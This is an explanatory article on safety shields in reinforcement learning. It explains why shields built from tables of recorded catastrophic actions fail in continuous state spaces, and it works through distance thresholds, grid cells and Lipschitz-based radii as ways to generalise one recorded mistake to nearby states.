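# Why shields built from recorded mistakes fail in continuous state spaces, and how they can be made to generalise

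## Shields and the database of past mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a filter between an agent and its environment that blocks unsafe actions. Engineers can calculate a shield from a model of the environment before training starts, or build one from the agent's own accidents. In the second approach, whenever an action ends in catastrophe, the system stores the situation and the action in a database and forbids that combination from then on. This needs no model and is meant to stop any recorded mistake from happening twice. But the shield acts only when the agent returns to exactly the same situation, which almost never happens when situations are described by continuous quantities such as position and speed. The agent can therefore make nearly the same mistake again and again without being blocked. Researchers have found several ways to apply one recorded mistake to other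 situations as well, but these methods differ considerably in what can be guaranteed about them.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives the *state*, a description of its situation, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent picks actions using a *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training usually runs in *episodes*, which begin in a starting state and end when, for example, the agent reaches its goal or crashes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its running example. The state is the cell of a city grid where the drone hovers, the actions are moves north, east, south and west, and the drone receives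 a reward for delivering a package.

The aim of all this, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it, is a policy that maximises

$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0\right],$$

the expected sum of the rewards $R(s_t,a_t)$ from the starting state $s_0$ to the last step $T$. Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor slightly below 1, so that they count for less.

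Nothing in that formula prevents the agent from causing harm while it learns. The agent finds out what an action does by taking it, and some actions are too harmful to try even once. An engineer can attach a large negative reward to crashes, or track a separate safety cost and set a limit on it. Both tend to reduce accidents, but neither rules out another one. Shielding instead blocks the actions it identifies as unsafe before the agent can take them.

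### What a shield does to a policy

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, define a shield as a function $S(s,a)$ that returns 1 if the agent may take action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if it may not. Applying the shield turns the policy $\pi$ into a shielded policy:

$$\pi^{S}(a|s)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{Z}\,\pi(a|s)\,S(s,a) & \text{if } \sum_{a'}S(s,a')\geq 1,\\[2mm] \pi_{\text{default}}(a|s) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s)\,S(s,a').$$

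Multiplying by $S(s,a)$ gives every forbidden action a probability of zero. Dividing by $Z$ scales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the drone's policy gives north, east and south the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield forbids north. Then $Z=0.5$, and the drone flies east with probability 0.6 and south with probability 0.4.

The second line of the formula covers states where the shield forbids every action. The agent must still act in these states, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action.

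This formula removes actions before the agent chooses, which Könighofer and colleagues call pre-shielding. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Post-shields are easier to add to an existing system because they only overwrite the action, but they can confuse learning unless the program credits the reward to the action the agent actually took rather than the one it first chose.

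In either arrangement, the result depends on the accuracy of $S$. If $S$ forbids a safe action (a *false alarm*), the agent may lose its best option. If it allows an unsafe one (a *missed mistake*), nothing else in the formula will block it. It therefore matters how the zeros in $S$ are chosen.

### Zeros from a specification

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, computed the whole function before training. Their method takes a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. It also takes an abstraction, which is a coarse model of how the environment can change. An algorithm combines the two into a game in which the environment can make any move the model permits, and finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the agent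 in those states and blocks all others.

A water tank example shows how a shield can forbid an unsafe action without anyone first having to record a mistake. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

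Alshiekh and colleagues concede that their approach needs a model that describes, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe and when, and they argue that nobody can avoid this if safety depends on the state. Könighofer and colleagues add that the guarantees hold only relative to the model, so the shield gives no protection where the model leaves out something that matters for safety.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that makes the approach much easier to use. The library computes the risk of every state-action pair in a model once, before training. This risk is the probability of ending up in an unsafe state even if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The resulting table covers all the model's states, including ones the agent has never visited. The user sets a threshold, and the shield masks every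 action whose risk exceeds it. If all the actions exceed it, the shield allows only the least risky one. A translation step maps each raw observation to a model state, so the shield doesn't need a continuous reading to repeat exactly. Someone still has to write the model, which remains the hard part for most environments.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relax that demand a little by assuming that the designer knows which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. Their program estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and recomputes the shield as the data accumulate. Early estimates are imprecise. If the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Too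 much caution can prevent the agent from gathering the data needed to determine whether the action is safe enough.

### The tabular shield

Shperberg and colleagues began with the case where nobody can say in advance which actions are catastrophic. Their example is a self-driving car that encounters, for the first time, a dog jumping into the road. They accept that the first accident may happen, but want to prevent that car and every other car in the fleet from having another like it.

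Formally, they assume a true safety label for every pair of state and action. A pair is *catastrophic* if its label is 0, and the agent starts out without knowing any of the labels. It then works through a sequence of closely related environments that all share the same labels, while a program maintains a table $\mathcal{T}$ of the catastrophic pairs discovered so far:

1. At the start $\mathcal{T}$ is empty, so the shield allows everything.
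2. Before each action, the program looks up the current state together with each available action. A pair in $\mathcal{T}$ gets $S(s,a)=0$ and any other pair gets $S(s,a)=1$. The masking formula does the rest.
3. The agent acts. Along with the reward it receives the safety label of the pair it has just executed.
4. If the label is 0, the program adds the pair to $\mathcal{T}$, and in the basic version it stays there for good.

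Agents can easily share one table or give each other copies, because the entries contain only states and actions, not information about an agent's neural network or current goal.

The lookup also means the shield doesn't have to predict anything. *Safety through Permissibility* makes this point about action-based shields in general: a shield that must keep the agent inside a set of safe states has to predict where each action leads, while one with a list of unsafe actions only has to check the list.

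The shields in *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) also block actions that the agent's experience suggests are unsafe. The tabular shield makes no such inference, which explains both its strengths and its weakness.

If the labels are right, the shield never raises a false alarm, since every pair in the table led to catastrophe. It also gives the *never-repeat guarantee*, which means that once the agent has executed a catastrophic pair and the program has recorded it, the agent will not execute that pair again. This caps the number of accidents at one per catastrophic pair. If several agents share a table, the cap applies to the whole group, provided each new entry reaches the others before they act. Because safety labels don't depend on the task, an agent keeps its protection when it moves on to a new goal.

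The cap can still be very high, since an environment with a million catastrophic pairs allows a million different accidents. The masking formula also has a small gap. If the table contains every action available in some state, the default policy takes over, and whatever it picks is a recorded mistake unless it has an extra emergency action.

Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge three assumptions. One is that the environment is discrete, because in a continuous one the chance of meeting the same state twice is effectively zero. Another is that the agent can recognise a catastrophic action when it takes one, although the action that causes a car crash may come well before the crash itself. They suggest that a simulator or human accident investigators could label the action afterwards.

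The shield also needs its table of catastrophic state-action pairs to fit in memory. One way to save space is to replace the table with a Bloom filter, which is a fixed array of bits. Several hash functions map each catastrophic pair to positions in the array, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To query a pair, the program checks whether all of that pair's positions hold a 1. A recorded pair always passes this check, so the shield still guarantees that no recorded mistake is repeated. But other entries may have set all the bits for a safe pair, and then the shield raises a false alarm. Another remedy is to delete entries that haven't come up for a long time, on the grounds that an improved policy will rarely choose the actions that were mistakes early in training. This avoids the false alarms but loses the guarantee for every deleted pair.

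### The LavaGrid experiment

Shperberg and colleagues added the tabular shield to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. They called the result ShieldPPO and tested it in LavaGrid, a small grid world they designed.

The agent has to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal. It observes a window of 5 by 5 tiles in the direction it faces, along with the relative position of the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10. Stepping into lava earns −1000 and ends the episode. Every other step carries a term proportional to the remaining distance, at most 1 in size. (The paper prints this term without a minus sign, but agents that hardly move end up with a negative return, so it presumably works as a penalty.)

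Each episode has a new lava layout, drawn from a long-tailed distribution. About 94% of episodes contain no lava. Each of the rest has one of about $2\times10^{25}$ possible layouts, a few of which are fairly common and most of which are extremely rare. Lava is more likely along the best path to the goal. It comes in three types: red (94% of lava tiles), blue (5%) and purple (1%).

The comparison covered plain PPO and three safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) enforces a limit on safety costs at each policy update. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) gives extra weight to the worst outcomes and was tested in a cautious and a bolder setting. All results are means over five runs.

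With a single agent, ShieldPPO quickly converged to the optimal policy and was the only algorithm to do so reliably. CPO converged a little more slowly to a good but suboptimal policy. The other safe algorithms ended with negative returns. Both versions of WCSAC learned to stand almost still, which gave them the lowest rate of mistakes. Plain PPO mostly stopped moving too, though it found the optimal policy in some runs.

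Shperberg and colleagues conjecture that PPO freezes because it is repeatedly penalised for the same mistakes. The rewards make this plausible. Ignoring step penalties, heading for the goal has zero expected return when $10(1-p)=1000p$, where $p$ is the chance of ending in lava. This gives $p\approx 0.0099$, so an agent that hits lava on more than about one trip in a hundred loses more than it gains on average. Roughly six episodes in a hundred contain lava, much of it on the best path. A shielded agent is penalised once for each common layout, after which heading for the goal is worthwhile.

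ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. This is unsurprising, because the table makes repetition impossible in a discrete world with correct labels, and labelling is easy in LavaGrid, where the fatal step is always the last one. The more important finding is that the shield also helped the agent earn more reward.

A second experiment used ten agents, each with its own sequence of layouts from the same distribution. When all ten shared one shield, they converged to the optimal policy about 10 times faster than when each had its own, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. A speedup close to the number of agents is roughly what one would expect if most of the learning time is spent encountering each common layout for the first time. Without a shield, the agents didn't reach even a good suboptimal policy.

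In a third experiment the goal could lie in any of three corners, and every tile had a 0.5% chance of lava. ShieldPPO reached the optimal policy after 30,000 steps on average and 50,000 in the worst case. All the other algorithms learned not to move.

These results come from a task that Shperberg and colleagues deliberately designed so that an agent could not generalise from one mistake to another. Each layout represents a different kind of event. For example, red lava on one square might represent a dog in front of the car, and on the next square a patch of ice. The agent cannot see the lava and receives only a code identifying the current layout. (Layouts with a probability below $2\times10^{-8}$ all share one code.) The codes have no similarities that a learner could use, so a table that treats every mistake as unique misses no opportunity to generalise.

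On a real road, a shield that blocks only the stored pairs would miss many mistakes, since braking too late at 20 metres from the car in front is practically the same mistake as braking too late at 19.9 metres. The group's next paper, *A Rule-based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022), addressed a driving problem and replaced the stored pairs with rules, so that the shield could use one accident to block other mistakes with the same outcome.

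## Why an exact match almost never occurs

The tabular shield works only when the current state exactly matches a stored one. Shperberg and colleagues conceded that the chance of this is effectively zero in a continuous environment. Under a continuous probability distribution, any single state has probability zero, so storing more mistakes doesn't make a match more likely.

### Single points have probability zero

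For a continuous quantity, probability applies to ranges of values rather than to single values. Suppose a car's speed at the next time step is uncertain, with a *probability density* of 0.2 per metre per second near 20 metres per second. The chance that the speed falls in a narrow range around 20 is then roughly 0.2 times the width of the range, which is 2% for a range 0.1 wide and 0.02% for a range 0.001 wide. A single value is a range of width zero, so its probability is zero. The car will still have some exact speed at the next step, but the chance that it matches a speed recorded beforehand is zero.

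The same reasoning covers a whole table. Let $h_t$ stand for everything that has happened up to step $t$, let $f(x\mid h_t)$ be the density of the next state given that history, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the states in the table. Then

$$P\big(s_{t+1}\in\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}\mid h_t\big)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(s_{t+1}=x_i\mid h_t)\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int_{\{x_i\}}f(x\mid h_t)\,dx\;=\;0.$$

The contents of the table depend on what the agent did earlier, but for any given history they are a fixed, finite list, so the bound applies at this step and every later one. If the first state of each episode also has a density, the probability that the shield ever finds a match is zero, because the probability of a match is zero at each step and these probabilities sum to zero even over infinitely many steps.

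A match requires all the numbers in the state to agree, so one number with a density is enough to rule out a match, even if the others are discrete. The argument also works for any set of actions. If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the action would have to match as well.

The same problem arises in the mathematics of random processes. A *Markov chain* is a process whose next state depends only on the current one, and an agent with a fixed policy usually produces one. In a discrete space, a chain is *irreducible* if it can eventually get from any state to any other with positive probability. The French lecture notes *Processus aléatoires et applications* (2024) change this definition for continuous spaces, where the probability of moving to a single point is zero, and require instead that the chain can reach every open set, roughly every region with some volume. *General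 state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* also replaces single states with sets. A shield for a continuous space needs the same change, from stored points to regions around them.

The argument requires the next state to have a density *given the history*, and a continuous long-run distribution of states is not enough. *Recurrence of Stationary Sequences* (Geman, Horowitz and Zinn, 1976) proves that a sequence can be certain to return to its exact starting value even though its values have a continuous distribution. It also shows that this cannot happen if the sequence has a strong mixing property, under which events far apart in time are nearly independent.

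A stalled robot is a simpler example of exact repetition. The position where it stops has a continuous distribution, but once it has stopped, its position is the same at every step. Such repeats do little to help a shield, because by the time the program records a catastrophic pair, the agent has already left that state, and the next episode usually begins somewhere else.

### A guarantee that prevents nothing

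Without a match, $S(s,a)=1$ for every pair the program looks up. The scaling factor $Z$ in the masking formula is then also 1, so the shielded policy is identical to the original. ShieldPPO becomes plain PPO with an extra lookup before each action.

Meanwhile, the table keeps growing. The number of catastrophic pairs limits its size in a discrete environment, but in a continuous one these pairs usually fill whole regions, which contain infinitely many points, so the table has no size limit. An agent that crashes in 5% of 20,000 episodes would add about 1,000 entries, none of which would block an action.

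The never-repeat guarantee still holds, since the agent will not execute a recorded pair again, but it would also hold without a shield. This guarantee set ShieldPPO apart from its competitors in LavaGrid, but in a continuous environment every algorithm would meet it, even one that kept crashing in almost the same way.

In a continuous state space, deleting old entries from a table that has grown too large does no harm, because the program would never have used them. Replacing the table with a Bloom filter saves memory but works worse than keeping the plain table, because the filter occasionally raises false alarms. Its hash functions send neighbouring states to unrelated positions, so a state close to a recorded mistake is no more likely to trigger it than any other state. Any action it did block would be the result of a chance hash collision, and these collisions would become more common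 as the filter filled up.

### Where exact matches do occur

Some environments do bring the agent back to exactly the same state. In *Model-Free Episodic Control*, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) measured how often this happened to an agent with a memory much like the tabular shield's, except that it recorded successes. Its table held the highest total reward that had ever followed each state-action pair. In five Atari video games, the share of state-action pairs with an exact match in the table was about 10% in *Frostbite* and *River Raid*, 45% in *Space Invaders*, 50% in *Ms. Pac-Man* and 60% in *Q\*bert*. In Labyrinth, a three-dimensional environment seen from the player's viewpoint, it was below 0.1% on all three levels.

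Blundell and colleagues say the Atari figures are high because the same action in the same state always has the same result and every episode began in one of only thirty states. Their agent also took a random action only about once in 200 decisions, so it could retrace long stretches of earlier games.

Labyrinth is deterministic too, but each episode started at a random location, facing a random direction, and the environment is visually much richer. The Labyrinth tables also held 100,000 entries per action instead of a million. The smaller tables may explain part of the gap, but probably not a hundredfold or greater difference.

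Exact matches can also occur in a continuous space if every episode starts in the same state and the dynamics are deterministic. Simulations in the physics engine MuJoCo are deterministic, according to its documentation, *Simulation*. With five discrete actions, the agent can then be in at most $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, different states after ten steps, so a table could find matches early in an episode. If the policy is also deterministic, the agent follows a single path until training changes the policy, and a record of a crash on that path would work as intended.

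These conditions rarely hold during training. Most agents choose actions partly at random to explore. When the actions are continuous, this randomness typically gives the next state a probability density, even if the simulator is deterministic. Each policy update also tends to move the agent off its old path.

Designers of test environments often add randomness on purpose. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo*, the documentation for a widely used set of simulated robots, lists eleven environments, all of which add random noise to a fixed starting state. In one of them, the running robot in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the simulator draws starting positions from a uniform distribution and starting velocities from a normal distribution, so the first state of each episode has a probability density. According to MuJoCo's documentation, small differences grow exponentially in many physical systems, so the noise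 doesn't necessarily fade afterwards.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm, the Brute, that does well in Atari games by exploiting their determinism. To discourage such strategies, the paper proposes *sticky actions* as a standard part of training and testing. With some probability, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. The agent can still reach the same states, but it is less likely to retrace its path.

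Even a deterministic simulator may give different results on different computers. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a page in the documentation for the robot-training framework Isaac Lab, promises identical results for rigid bodies only on the same hardware and with the same software version. A change in the order of calculations can alter the last digits of a number, and the simulations may then diverge. This is a problem for agents that share a table of recorded mistakes, because one agent's record may not match even when another agent does exactly the same thing on a different machine.

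Clipped variables are another exception, because clipping gives single values a positive probability. A distance sensor with a range of 3 metres may return the same reading for an obstacle at 4 metres and one at 40. The highway-env driving simulator also clips observations to a fixed range by default (*Source code for highway_env.envs.common.observation*). But a full match would require every continuous number in the state to be at a limit at the same time.

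Exact matches mostly occur where the shield isn't needed. In Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, the robot can perceive objects through *pseudo-lidar*, an imitation of a laser distance sensor. According to the documentation, the sensor gives readings only for objects within range. A robot with nothing nearby can therefore receive exactly the same readings many times, but it is in little danger of a collision. Close to an obstacle, at least some of the readings vary continuously.

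Finally, computers store numbers with finite precision, so every simulated state space is finite. Exact matches are therefore possible, but they are frequent only when a state consists of very few numbers. A number between 0 and 1 with 24 binary digits, roughly the precision of the common 32-bit format, has $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, possible values. If each state is one such number, the agent's states spread evenly over these values, and the table contains 1,000 of them, a match occurs on average about every 17,000 steps, or every 14 minutes at 20 steps a second. With two such numbers per state, there are $2^{48}$ combinations, and the average wait rises to about 450 years.

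### How long a near-return takes

An agent that never returns to a recorded state may still come close to it. How soon this happens depends on how much of its time it spends in that part of the state space. Kac (1947), in *On the Notion of Recurrence in Discrete Stochastic Processes*, proved a simple formula, now called Kac's lemma. If a process spends a fraction $p$ of its steps in some region, then

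$$\text{mean return time}=\frac{1}{p}\ \text{steps}.$$

The idea is that in $N$ steps the process is in the region about $pN$ times, so these times are on average $N/(pN)=1/p$ steps apart. The lemma applies to *stationary* processes, whose probabilities don't change over time, and requires that the chance of avoiding the region for $n$ steps falls to zero as $n$ grows. As the region shrinks to a single point with $p=0$, the average return time grows without limit, which fits the argument about exact matches.

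Suppose a state consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent's states spread evenly over all the combinations. A small cube of side 0.1 that contains a recorded mistake then has $p=0.1^d$, and one of side 0.01 has $p=0.01^d$. At 20 steps a second, the mean return times are:

| Numbers in the state | Side 0.1 | Side 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 steps (5 seconds) | 10,000 steps (8 minutes) |
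| 6 | 1 million steps (14 hours) | $10^{12}$ steps (1,600 years) |
| 10 | 10 billion steps (16 years) | $10^{20}$ steps (160 billion years) |

So even with a generous definition of "close", the gaps between visits are long once a state has more than a few numbers. Recording more mistakes shortens these gaps. For a state of ten numbers, 1,000 recorded mistakes in separate cubes of side 0.1 would reduce the time between visits to any of the cubes from 16 years to about six days. The record would also matter only if the agent were about to take the same action as before.

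Real agents visit some parts of the state space much more than others. A car that stays in its lane visits only a small fraction of the possible positions and speeds. The average time between returns to a dangerous situation depends only on $p$. If the car spends one step in 10,000 close to that situation, it returns there every 10,000 steps on average, whether the state has 6 numbers or 60. The table above is therefore too pessimistic for accidents on the agent's usual route and too optimistic for accidents in places it seldom goes. $p$ also shifts as the agent learns, because it depends on the policy, so the lemma is only a rough guide for periods in which the policy changes slowly.

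The formula also counts every step inside the region as a return, even one that directly follows another. Kac calls such a return a "fake recurrence" and notes that these dominate the average when time steps are very short. He also discusses a definition by the physicist Smoluchowski that leaves them out and measures the time from leaving the region to entering it again. Suppose the agent stays in a cube for 20 steps, or one second, on each visit. With two numbers and a side of 0.1, it then makes a separate visit about every 2,000 steps, or 100 seconds, instead of every 5 seconds. With ten numbers, the average time between visits rises from 16 years to more than 300.

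### The tabular shield in continuous environments

Shperberg and colleagues also tested the tabular shield in a continuous setting, in the driving study that introduced rule-based shields. They used six scenarios, including merging, turning left at an intersection and making a U-turn. The agent observed the location, velocity and heading of its own car and of the ten nearest vehicles. For each episode, the simulator randomised the vehicles' positions, starting speeds and behaviour. The agent had only five discrete actions, so matching the action would have been easy.

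The agent almost never visited exactly the same state twice in any of the scenarios, and PPO with the tabular shield performed the same as plain PPO. Shperberg and colleagues therefore left the tabular shield out of their plots. In LavaGrid, PPO with the tabular shield had clearly beaten plain PPO, so the shield's success there depended on states that could recur.

In a later study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (2024), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues counted how often the tabular shield acted. They used it as a baseline for their own shield, ADVICE, which learns to tell safe and unsafe state-action pairs apart. They added the tabular shield to Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions, and trained a simulated car on five Safety Gymnasium tasks. The car had to reach a goal, press the right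 button or drive in a circle while avoiding obstacles or hazardous areas. In the goal tasks, it received 32 lidar readings between 0 and 1, 16 for the goal and 16 for obstacles or hazards. Each action was two numbers between −1 and 1.

In an appendix to the paper, Bethell and colleagues explain that the shield rounded its stored values to one decimal place, which should make matches much more likely than with exact values. Even so, the shield never activated during training on any of the tasks, and the agent performed about as well as DDPG without a shield. They attribute the lack of matches to the large number of dimensions, since all the readings and both parts of the action had to agree.

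After rounding, each reading has 11 possible values, from 0.0 to 1.0, so the 32 readings have $11^{32}$, or about $2\times10^{33}$, possible combinations, even before the actions are counted. The chance of a match also depends on how often each combination occurs. If $p_k$ is the probability that the agent's readings form combination $k$, the readings at two independently chosen moments match with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$. This is about one in $2\times10^{33}$ only if all combinations are equally likely. If the car spent half its time with nothing in range, the readings at two independently chosen moments would match at least a quarter of the time, however many combinations were possible.

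The lidar readings are far from equally likely or independent. One goal and six obstacles leave many directions empty, and all empty directions give the same reading, so the car encounters only a small fraction of the $2\times10^{33}$ combinations. The fact that the shield never activated is much better evidence that it fails than the number of combinations.

Rounding often fails to make nearly identical states match, because two nearly equal numbers can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 0.449 rounds to 0.4, but 0.451 rounds to 0.5. Suppose two states differ by 0.01 in each of the 32 readings, and the readings lie at random positions relative to the boundaries. Each reading then has a 90% chance of rounding to the same value in both states. If the readings are independent, the chance that all 32 match is $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%.

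The main text of the paper describes the same baseline differently, as a shield that blocks actions within 0.1 of recorded pairs. That shield would match the two states in this example, whether it compared the readings one by one or used the straight-line distance between the states, which is about 0.06. The two descriptions therefore imply different shields, and the zero activations fit the rounding version more naturally. The discrepancy makes no difference for a shield that requires exact equality, because identical pairs match under either description. It matters more for shields that allow some tolerance, because if the main text is correct, even a margin of 0.1 was too small for the shield to act once.

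## Fixed cells and distance thresholds

The simplest fix is to let each recorded mistake cover the states around it. A program can round every state to a coarse grid and forbid the action throughout the cell where the mistake happened, or forbid it in every state within a fixed distance of the mistake. Both methods restore a limit on the number of accidents, which the tabular shield loses in a continuous space. But the shield now also blocks actions in states where nothing has gone wrong yet, and sometimes those actions are safe.

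### Cells

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry at 10 metres per second, and one of its actions is to hold this speed for one more second before braking. Braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car covers 10 metres during the extra second and another 10 while braking, so holding speed is unsafe if the gap is less than 20 metres.

Suppose the grid has cells 6 metres wide, with edges at 12, 18 and 24 metres, and the car crashes after holding its speed at a gap of 18.5 metres. The shield forbids the action from 18 to 24 metres. It raises false alarms between 20 and 24 metres, but still allows the action at 17.9 metres, where the crash would be worse. The protection extends 5.5 metres above the mistake and half a metre below it only because of where the grid lines lie.

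Smaller cells reduce the false alarms but put more pairs of nearby states in different cells, especially when a state has many numbers. The program could check the adjacent cells too, but there are $3^d-1$ of them when a state has $d$ numbers, which is 8 for two numbers and 59,048 for ten.

Grids do have the advantage of speed. The program computes the cell of the current state and looks it up directly, however many mistakes it has stored. (Grids are also more useful when a model of the system shows which cells are safe, but here the program has only a list of accidents.)

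### Distance thresholds

Measuring distance from the mistake itself removes the arbitrary edges. With a distance threshold $r$ and discrete actions, the shield becomes

$$S_r(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if some stored pair }(s_i,a)\text{ has } d(s,s_i)\le r,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, such as Euclidean distance. Setting $r=0$ gives back the tabular shield. If the actions are continuous, the distance has to include them too.

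After the crash at 18.5 metres, a shield with $r=1$ forbids the action from 17.5 to 19.5 metres and misses the unsafe states on both sides. With $r=5$, it forbids the action from 13.5 to 23.5 metres, which causes false alarms above 20 metres and still allows the action at 10 metres. Raising the threshold never reduces the number of false alarms or increases the number of missed mistakes. No threshold is right for this case, because the action is unsafe from 20 metres down to zero, while the shield forbids it in a region centred on the crash.

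The result also depends on the units. Suppose the state contains the gap in metres and the speed in metres per second. A difference of one metre then counts as much as a difference of one metre per second. If the engineer measures the gap in kilometres instead, it adds almost nothing to the distance between states, and the shield treats a lorry 10 metres ahead like one 200 metres ahead. Engineers can scale every variable to run from 0 to 1, but this gives the variables equal weight whether or not they matter equally to safety.

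Irrelevant variables distort distances more as their number grows. Suppose a state consists of 32 numbers between 0 and 1, of which only two affect safety, and the other 30 vary uniformly and independently. Each irrelevant number adds 1/6 on average to the squared distance between two states, so together they add 5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Two encounters that are identical in both relevant numbers are therefore typically about $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ apart. A difference of 0.5 in both relevant numbers adds only 0.5 to the squared distance, which is too little to stand out from the random variation. Learned distances are intended to solve this problem by giving irrelevant variables less weight.

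### When a radius is justified

A threshold has a firm basis if safety changes gradually and someone knows how fast. Let $g(s,a)$ be a *safety margin*, which is zero or positive when action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and negative when it is not. Suppose that for each action the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|g(s,a)-g(s',a)|\le L\,d(s,s').$$

Mathematicians call this condition *Lipschitz continuity* and $L$ a Lipschitz constant. If a recorded mistake at $s_0$ had margin $-m$, then in any other state

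$$g(s,a)\le -m+L\,d(s,s_0),$$

which is negative whenever $d(s,s_0)<m/L$. The action is therefore unsafe everywhere closer than $m/L$ to the mistake, and blocking it there can't cause a false alarm. With $m=0.2$ and $L=4$ the radius is 0.05. The argument gives no information about states farther away, so the shield may still miss mistakes there.

In the lorry example, the gap minus the distance the car needs is a natural margin. At 18.5 metres it was −1.5 metres. If the speed is always 10 metres per second, the margin changes by one metre for every metre of gap, so $L=1$ and the radius is 1.5 metres. The shield then forbids the action for gaps from just above 17 metres to just below 20, which is exactly where the danger ends. If the speed can vary up to 30 metres per second, $L$ must be at least as large as the fastest change anywhere in that range. The needed distance at speed $v$ is $v+v^2/10$,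 which grows by 7 metres for each extra metre per second at the top speed. In these units $L=\sqrt{1^2+7^2}\approx7.1$. Because the same $L$ applies everywhere, the fast change at top speed shrinks the justified radius around every recorded mistake, and here it falls to 0.21.

The larger difficulty is that accident databases usually record only that a crash occurred, which shows that the margin was negative but not by how much. For any threshold $r$, the true margin could be $g(s,a)=-Lr/2+L\,d(s,s_0)$. This function satisfies the Lipschitz condition and is consistent with the crash report, yet the action is safe at a distance of $r/2$. A crash label alone therefore does not justify any radius, even if $L$ is known. The program would also need a measurement, such as the impact speed or how many more metres the car needed to stop, and a way to convert it into a margin.

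Researchers more often apply the argument to safe states, where an agent can measure the margin without an accident. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, take a planetary rover as their example. The rover begins in places that are known to be safe and takes noisy measurements of safety wherever it goes. The program averages nearby measurements and calculates a lower bound $l(s')$ on the safety value of each state $s'$ in its current safe set. It certifies another state $s$ as safe if

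$$l(s')-L\,\|s-s'\|\ge h,$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable safety value. The rover may enter $s$ only if it can also get there and back through certified states. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm never violated the safety limit, and it found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method.

That result depends on a known $L$. A larger $L$ shortens the distance over which the rover can use one measurement to certify other states. It also makes the measurements themselves less useful, because averaging over a radius $\lambda$ can introduce an error of up to $L\lambda$, which more data at the same radius doesn't remove.

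The same condition can protect an agent between time steps. If an agent moves a distance $D$ in one step, safety could drop by as much as $LD/2$ halfway through and recover by the end, so that both recorded states look acceptable. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows for this by tightening the safety threshold, which has to be stricter when the steps are longer.

Some dangers have no finite $L$. A wheel at the edge of a ledge can go from safe to unsafe by moving a millimetre. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses discontinuous safety to illustrate why nobody can guarantee safe exploration without prior knowledge. An engineer may be able to choose a margin that changes gradually, such as the distance to the edge, but must again know where the danger lies.

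### How many mistakes remain

Even an unjustified threshold limits the number of accidents. After storing a mistake, the program blocks the same action everywhere within $r$ of the state where it occurred. Each new mistake with that action must therefore be farther than $r$ from all the earlier ones, and a bounded space can hold only a limited number of points at that spacing.

Suppose the state consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two states is their largest difference in any one number. With $r=0.1$, divide the space into cubes of side 0.1, of which there are $10^d$. Two states in the same cube differ by at most 0.1 in every number, so a mistake in a cube blocks the action throughout that cube. Each action can therefore cause at most $10^d$ mistakes:

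| Numbers in the state | Most mistakes per action |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 |
| 32 | $10^{32}$ |

This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because ten points fit along each axis with gaps slightly larger than 0.1. A grid of cells with side 0.1 gives the same limit. With Euclidean distance, the cubes in this argument must shrink to side $r/\sqrt d$, and the limit for a state of four numbers rises to 160,000.

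These limits assume that the program never deletes a mistake and that the default policy never executes a blocked action when every action is blocked. They hold even if the threshold is wrong. With $r=1$ in this example, each action could cause only one accident, after which the shield would forbid that action everywhere. Halving $r$ multiplies the limit by $2^d$, which is 4 for a state with two numbers and about 1,000 for one with ten. When the state has many numbers, a modest reduction in false alarms can therefore allow many more accidents.

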